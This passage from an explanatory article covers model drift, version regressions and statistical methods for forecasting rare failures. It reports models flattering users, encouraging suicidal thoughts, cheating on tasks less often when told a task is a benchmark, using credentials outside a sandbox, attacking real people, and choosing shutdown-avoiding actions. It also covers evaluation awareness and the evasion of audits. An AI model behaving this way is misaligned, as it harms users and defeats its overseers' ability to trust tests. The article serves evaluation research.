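Lu and colleagues also tried to stabilise the models with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis. If the minimum is 10 and a reply's activations come to 7, the method raises them to 10, but it leaves a value of 12 unchanged. On prompts that tried to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. These prompts impose a persona from the start, so the figure does not measure gradual drift. The team's evidence on gradual drift comes only from individual conversations. In one of them, Llama 3.3 70B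 gradually came to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced the change. The method requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

### Agents on long tasks

When a model works as an agent, its input grows mostly through its own actions. After an hour of programming, the input includes files the model has opened, commands it has run and error messages it has caused, while the user's request may be a few lines at the top. Anything unexpected in this input can increase the number of possible next steps, as the blocked corridor did for the warehouse robot.

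A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, showed in spring 2026 how much an agent depends on this history. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the product normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later read why it made each edit. On March 26, the company shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away, but the bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

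The weights had not changed, so the altered input caused these faults. But the episode was not a controlled experiment, and it gives no figure for how much worse the work became.

The conversation studies apply only partly to agents. Coding kept the persona stable in Lu and colleagues' experiments, so a programming agent seems more likely to go wrong because of a mistaken early assumption than because of a change in persona. But those conversations stopped at 15 turns, and an agent may take hundreds of steps. Restating the goal from time to time helped somewhat in both studies that tried it, and the software that runs an agent can do the same.

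### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Public argument about drift between versions began in the summer of 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the model's March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test in the study's first release, the model had to decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

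All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers that had no small factors, and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version often listed the possible divisors and then gave a result without dividing by any of them. In their view, the model's behaviour had changed without any loss of ability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities mainly from its long and expensive first training, and that the cheaper training that follows can change which of them it displays.

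Chen and colleagues later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and asked the models to reason step by step.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |

The March version of GPT-4 was therefore better than guessing on this mixture. The new composites came from the whole range, and many had obvious factors such as 2 or 5. The critics had removed such numbers, which probably explains why they found no skill. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason. Its average answer length fell from 638 characters to 4, and it called almost every number composite.

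Much of the fall thus came from a change in the model's usual behaviour, as the critics had argued, but that change had a large effect on the results. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this kind of change can break a product. Knowing that another prompt would still bring out the ability is little help to a customer whose own prompt has stopped working. The change may even be intended as an improvement. In the study's programming test, the June version added text around its code, which made the output fail for anyone who ran it directly.

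### Changes that the companies' tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which probably favoured agreeable answers. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but no test in the release process measured flattery, and the company released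 the update. OpenAI had already released five major updates under the name GPT-4o in a year. In the last week of April, a user of "GPT-4o" could have used the old version, the new one, the new one with an emergency change to its system prompt, and then the old one again.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a word of Thai. The third, in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable token from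 consideration. It appeared only with certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the routing problem had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Once this happened to a user, it was likely to happen again, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited what its engineers could read.

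The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning was one of three changes that made the product worse in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested this line for weeks and found no harm. When it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, it found that this line lowered the score on one test by 3%.

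The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface saw no change. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

Some changes build up over several versions. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to a reward that favoured metaphors about creatures, which it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in others. The habit also spread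 to answers without the Nerdy setting. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

### Pinned versions and monitoring

Developers who build on a model can guard against changes by pinning a version. They request a dated release instead of the current one, and the provider agrees to keep serving it. Pinning would have protected a developer from the flattering GPT-4o update if an earlier release was available, but it does not prevent server faults. It is also temporary, and in 2023 OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor complained. People who use a finished product such as Claude Code get whatever system prompt and settings the company has chosen that day.

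Customers also have no direct way to check that a provider is keeping its promise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap test. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the test compares the average of several readings from before a given date with the average of several from after it. To judge whether the two averages differ by more than chance, it shuffles the readings between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled averages differ by at least as much.

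The method could detect a single step of further training on small models that the team had altered. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an established method that compares whole texts. The team followed 189 endpoints, addresses at which a provider serves a particular model, for over four months. They found nine likely changes on the 14 endpoints run by Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. The rate was 0.8 on the 71 endpoints run by Chutes.

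*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes to a model from its output tokens alone, because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, report token probabilities. The method uses near-ties, where the top tokens are almost equally likely and the answer can vary even at the lowest temperature. The team sends random inputs three times each at that temperature and keeps those that produce more than one token. Even a tiny change to the model can make it start giving the same token every time for such an input. The team found usable near-ties on most of the 131 endpoints it tested.

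Both methods detect that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. They can flag a move to different chips even when the answers are as good as before, and they may miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

Regression tests more directly measure what users care about. A developer keeps a fixed set of questions with known answers, runs it on each new version, and compares the scores. The test can find only the kinds of change its questions cover. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, and presumably none for mentions of goblins. A set of single questions would also miss a fault like the one in Claude Code, which appeared only after a user left a session idle for an hour.

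### How many questions it takes to detect a fall

Even a change that the questions do cover can hide in the noise. Suppose a model used to answer 90% of a certain kind of question correctly and a new version answers 85%. A developer puts n questions to each version and wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

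where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the chance of detection. Here the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 680 questions for each version. With only 100, the developer would notice the fall about one time in five.

| Success rate after a fall from 90% | Questions needed for each version |
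|---|---|
| 80% | 200 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 87% | 1,770 |
| 89% | 14,700 |

The formula treats all the answers as independent. Putting the same questions to both versions can reduce the number of questions needed, because hard questions are then hard for both. If the new version gets 7% of all the questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects the old one's answers on only 2%, about 280 questions are enough. The reduction disappears if answers vary so much between attempts that the two versions' results on the same question are unrelated. A developer with few questions can also ask each one several times, though this reveals changes only on those questions.

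A developer who tests a model every day, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. To reduce this to one a year and keep the same chance of noticing a fall to 85%, the developer would need to ask about 1,300 questions a day.

The calculation also helps explain why Anthropic's misdirected requests were hard to find. When they made up 0.8% of traffic, a test with a normal score of 90% would have needed about 28,000 questions on each side of the comparison to detect them, even if every misdirected answer had been wrong. In the worst hour, about 100 on each side would have been enough, but only if the test ran during that hour and its questions reached the servers independently. The questions might well not have been independent, because the system tended to send a user back to the same server. Anthropic has since committed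 to running quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

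## What evaluators can forecast from a limited number of tests

A modest random sample of realistic requests is enough to estimate how often a model fails, unless its failures are very rare. If they are, a sample of practical size will probably contain none, and the evaluator has to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

### What a thousand tests without a failure can show

Suppose that a model gets through 1,000 independent tests without failing. If it fails on a share p of all requests, the chance of such a clean run is

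(1 − p)^1000

A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. When a model passes all 1,000, statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a model with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance that this many tests would catch a one-in-a-million failure |
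|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 95% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. But 1,000 tests without a failure can hardly distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a million requests, and the second model should fail about ten times in ten million uses.

The bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. A thousand tests on school homework give no bound for medical questions. The tests must also be independent. If the thousand tests are 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, they count as only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. The evaluator must also recognise failures. If the grading software misses half of them, the bound doubles. The bound applies only to the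 version tested, since an update can change the failure rate.

### Answers that could have gone wrong

A single answer either passes or fails, so a pass reveals little about how likely the model was to fail. Two requests may both receive safe answers even though one has a 10% chance of a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour, which in this example is being harmful.

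*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much evaluators can miss when they collect only one answer per request. The team gave five small assistants 313 requests they should refuse, without trying to trick them into answering. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

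| | Greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Evaluators can also rank models wrongly when they use small samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, but less safe beyond that.

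Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many samples even rare mistakes add up. If every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still report a harmful answer to about 63% of the requests. Olmo-3-7B's figure was 17.9%, so the judge seems to have erred much less often, at least on refusals like Olmo's. Most of the large increases are therefore probably real.

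### Forecasting from the highest-risk inputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred in the tests. They look only at the inputs with the highest probabilities, because those carry most of the risk. In a set of 1,000 test inputs, the highest probability is roughly the level that one input in 1,000 reaches, and the second highest is roughly the level that one in 500 reaches. They use these levels to estimate the level that one input in 100,000 will reach.

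The evaluator first estimates the elicitation probability p of each test input and converts it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher risk, and the conversion puts tiny and large probabilities on one manageable scale. The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them:

ln S = aψ + b

Here S is the share of inputs with a score above ψ, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. Extending the line gives the score that one input in n will exceed:

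Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

To turn this score back into a probability, the evaluator calculates e^(−e^(−Q)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as floods and record temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces the straight line.

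Suppose that the fit gives a = −2.3 and b = −11.5 (invented numbers).

| One input in | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.000000002 | within the test set |
| 1,000 | −2 | 0.0006 | within the test set |
| 10,000 | −1 | 0.07 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.37 | forecast |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test inputs would almost certainly have seen no failures, since even the worst input fails only about once in 1,600 attempts. Yet the forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 inputs is more than one in three.

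Evaluators can also use the same line to forecast the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every input once. That chance can be high even if no single input is very risky. If each of 10,000 inputs has a 0.02% chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

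To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for harmful information about each of 19 dangerous substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to provide it. From 100, 500 or 1,000 of these requests, they forecast the highest value of that probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

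| | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the team forecast from 900 inputs to 90,000, 86% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

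An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probabilities were so small that the error would make no practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The team mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which it could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. That probability excludes answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 inputs and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst input would fail more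 than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested inputs that were not attacks, using 100,000 generated system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical assistance. The model had to choose between two actions, one of which, the bad choice, might gain it power or prevent a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. On questions where no test prompt had yet made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The method's advantage was smaller in these cases, where a developer most needs a forecast.

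A commercial service handles billions of requests, so a forecast from 1,000 tests would have to extend by a factor of a million or more. Jones and colleagues expect that the line could be extended that far, but this is hard to check. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting from the pattern how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how a forecast could fail, because in summer many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above it would not reveal the drop.

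### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separated the forecast's error into parts, one of which is noise in the ranking of the test inputs. The method assumes that about one input in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. On the logarithmic scale used for the fit, the average fraction is closer to one in 1,800. The method therefore overestimates how common the top scores are, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high.

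This fits the finding that Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk in only about a third of cases. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, described the bias towards overestimation as favourable to safety. The current version, however, points out that an overestimate is not a reliable safety margin when its size depends on the model and the test set.

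Another part of the error comes from the shape of the distribution. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs become rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

The most serious underestimates occur when the tests miss a rare kind of input that is very likely to cause failures. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of one prompt in a hundred million that gets a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion real ones would include about a hundred. Even if the line fitted the test results well, it would describe only the ordinary prompts.

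Real conversations seem to contain such surprises. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

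The difference between the two studies may come from their inputs. Jones and colleagues had one language model write all the requests about a given substance from one instruction, so the requests probably resembled one another. Real users' prompts are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to leave out a dangerous kind.

### Training a model to fail predictably

No formula can forecast a model's behaviour on rare inputs from its behaviour on common ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error of the forecast. They call this error the forecastability loss.

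A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one trial that did not guard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score.

The team tested this version on a password game. The system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and the user tried to extract it. About one prompt in 300 was an attack that a program had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised attacks, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk made it about as safe, but reduced the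 error by a factor of less than 6.

The score covered only the first token of each reply, so the model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. The researchers checked this with 8,064 longer replies from a version with 4 billion weights. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model did so in none.

The other results were weaker. In a second experiment, a program learned to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and the new training improved the forecast about as much as ordinary training for better performance did. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the new training that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

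The training experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights. The team also tested only the kinds of input that it had used in training, so developers can use the method to prepare a forecast for rare inputs that they know about and can generate, but it offers less protection against kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet.

### Rare answers to one request

A failure can be rare because few inputs can cause it, or because the inputs that can cause it rarely do. In the second case, evaluators need an efficient way to measure the tiny probability that a given input produces the failure. With plain sampling, they would need about 100,000 answers to a single request to see a one-in-10,000 answer ten times.

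Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by drawing from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then correcting the estimate for the change. Wu and Hilton applied it to inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They generated inputs by precisely defined rules and estimated how often the model's top choice would be a particular, very unlikely token. Importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce that token, beat methods that extrapolated from the model's scores. The setting was artificial, since it involved single tokens and no random sampling of answers.

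*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the idea to full answers. The team makes an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from this version and give each harmful one a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The sum of these weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates the original model's elicitation probability. Suppose that the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time and that each is 10,000 times less likely under the original model. In 500 samples, about 100 answers would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is 100/10,000/500, or one in 50,000. (The numbers are invented, and real answers have different weights.)

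If the two versions differ too much, a few answers receive huge weights and the estimate becomes erratic. The team therefore blends the two models' probabilities, or uses the unsafe version for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. With these adjustments, the method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

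Pernice and Aranguri (2026) use a less safe model in another way. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, they blend its token scores with the original's:

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score

At α = 0 the blend is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. They found that when the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α increases, so they extend the line to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the forecast for the original model would be one in 100,000.

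They tested this on Qwen 3 4B by trying to identify, among requests it had refused 100 times in a row, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test measures only how well a method ranks the requests, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would score just as well. The version of importance sampling used for comparison also drew from the less safe model alone, without the adjustments that made importance sampling work well in the other study. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models.

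A precise estimate for one request may not hold when another user words the request differently. *Tail Risks* reports a test in which another model reworded 309 of the paper's requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in ten million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. A few rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly, but a difference this large means evaluators have to sample wordings as well as answers.

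The team then used its estimates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. For example, if 1% of requests have an elicitation probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 requests does is 63%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The split was random, so almost every original request had rewordings in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

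These methods suit developers better than outside evaluators. The method in *Tail Risks* requires the model's weights, and Pernice and Aranguri's method requires a less safe version of the same model. Jones and colleagues' method can work from repeated samples alone, but this takes much more compute.

### When a model suspects a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. A model that can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently in each. A larger sample then only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models reason about how to respond strategically when they notice a test.

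Anthropic reported this problem when it released two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Suspicion of being tested appeared in their output more often than in that of any other recent Claude model. The company said this makes their behaviour in real-world use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

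In the same announcement, Anthropic reported testing Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. If the scenarios were independent, the margin of error on the 3.1% is less than one percentage point. That margin covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

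The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual. In the worst case, it would behave well whenever it suspected a test. If it did so in 96% of 1,000 tests, only the other 40 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no failures in those 40, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate when unsuspecting would be about 7%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 tests would give. More tests would help only if the model failed to recognise some of them.

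The error in a forecast therefore depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A judge model based these scores on readings of the models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

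*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who saw only the runs with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate without it by a factor of about five. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint about what the user wanted.

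In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hobbhahn (2025) described evidence pointing the same way. Removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Evaluators would then forecast too little of this behaviour if the model recognised their tests.

A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team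 advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real may make the same mistake in real use.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that if models can often detect audits and conceal their aims, evaluators should not expect an audit to catch them. It suggests measuring how well a model can notice and evade an audit, and using that to decide how far to trust the result. A clean record would be more convincing from a model that is bad at both.

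Evaluators can also try to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) asks for outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity, so they can detect suspicion that a model doesn't express and alter its activations during a test. If suppressing the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, the change would give some idea of how far off the ordinary test results are. But altering a model's activations may affect more than its suspicion, so its behaviour afterwards is not necessarily what users would see.

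After release, evaluators can apply the calculation for failure-free runs to a random sample of real requests. The sample comes from real use, so it avoids the mismatch a test can have, and it can include requests that the model misclassifies as tests. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and using the fitted line to forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. Developers still need a forecast before release for failures too serious to allow even once.
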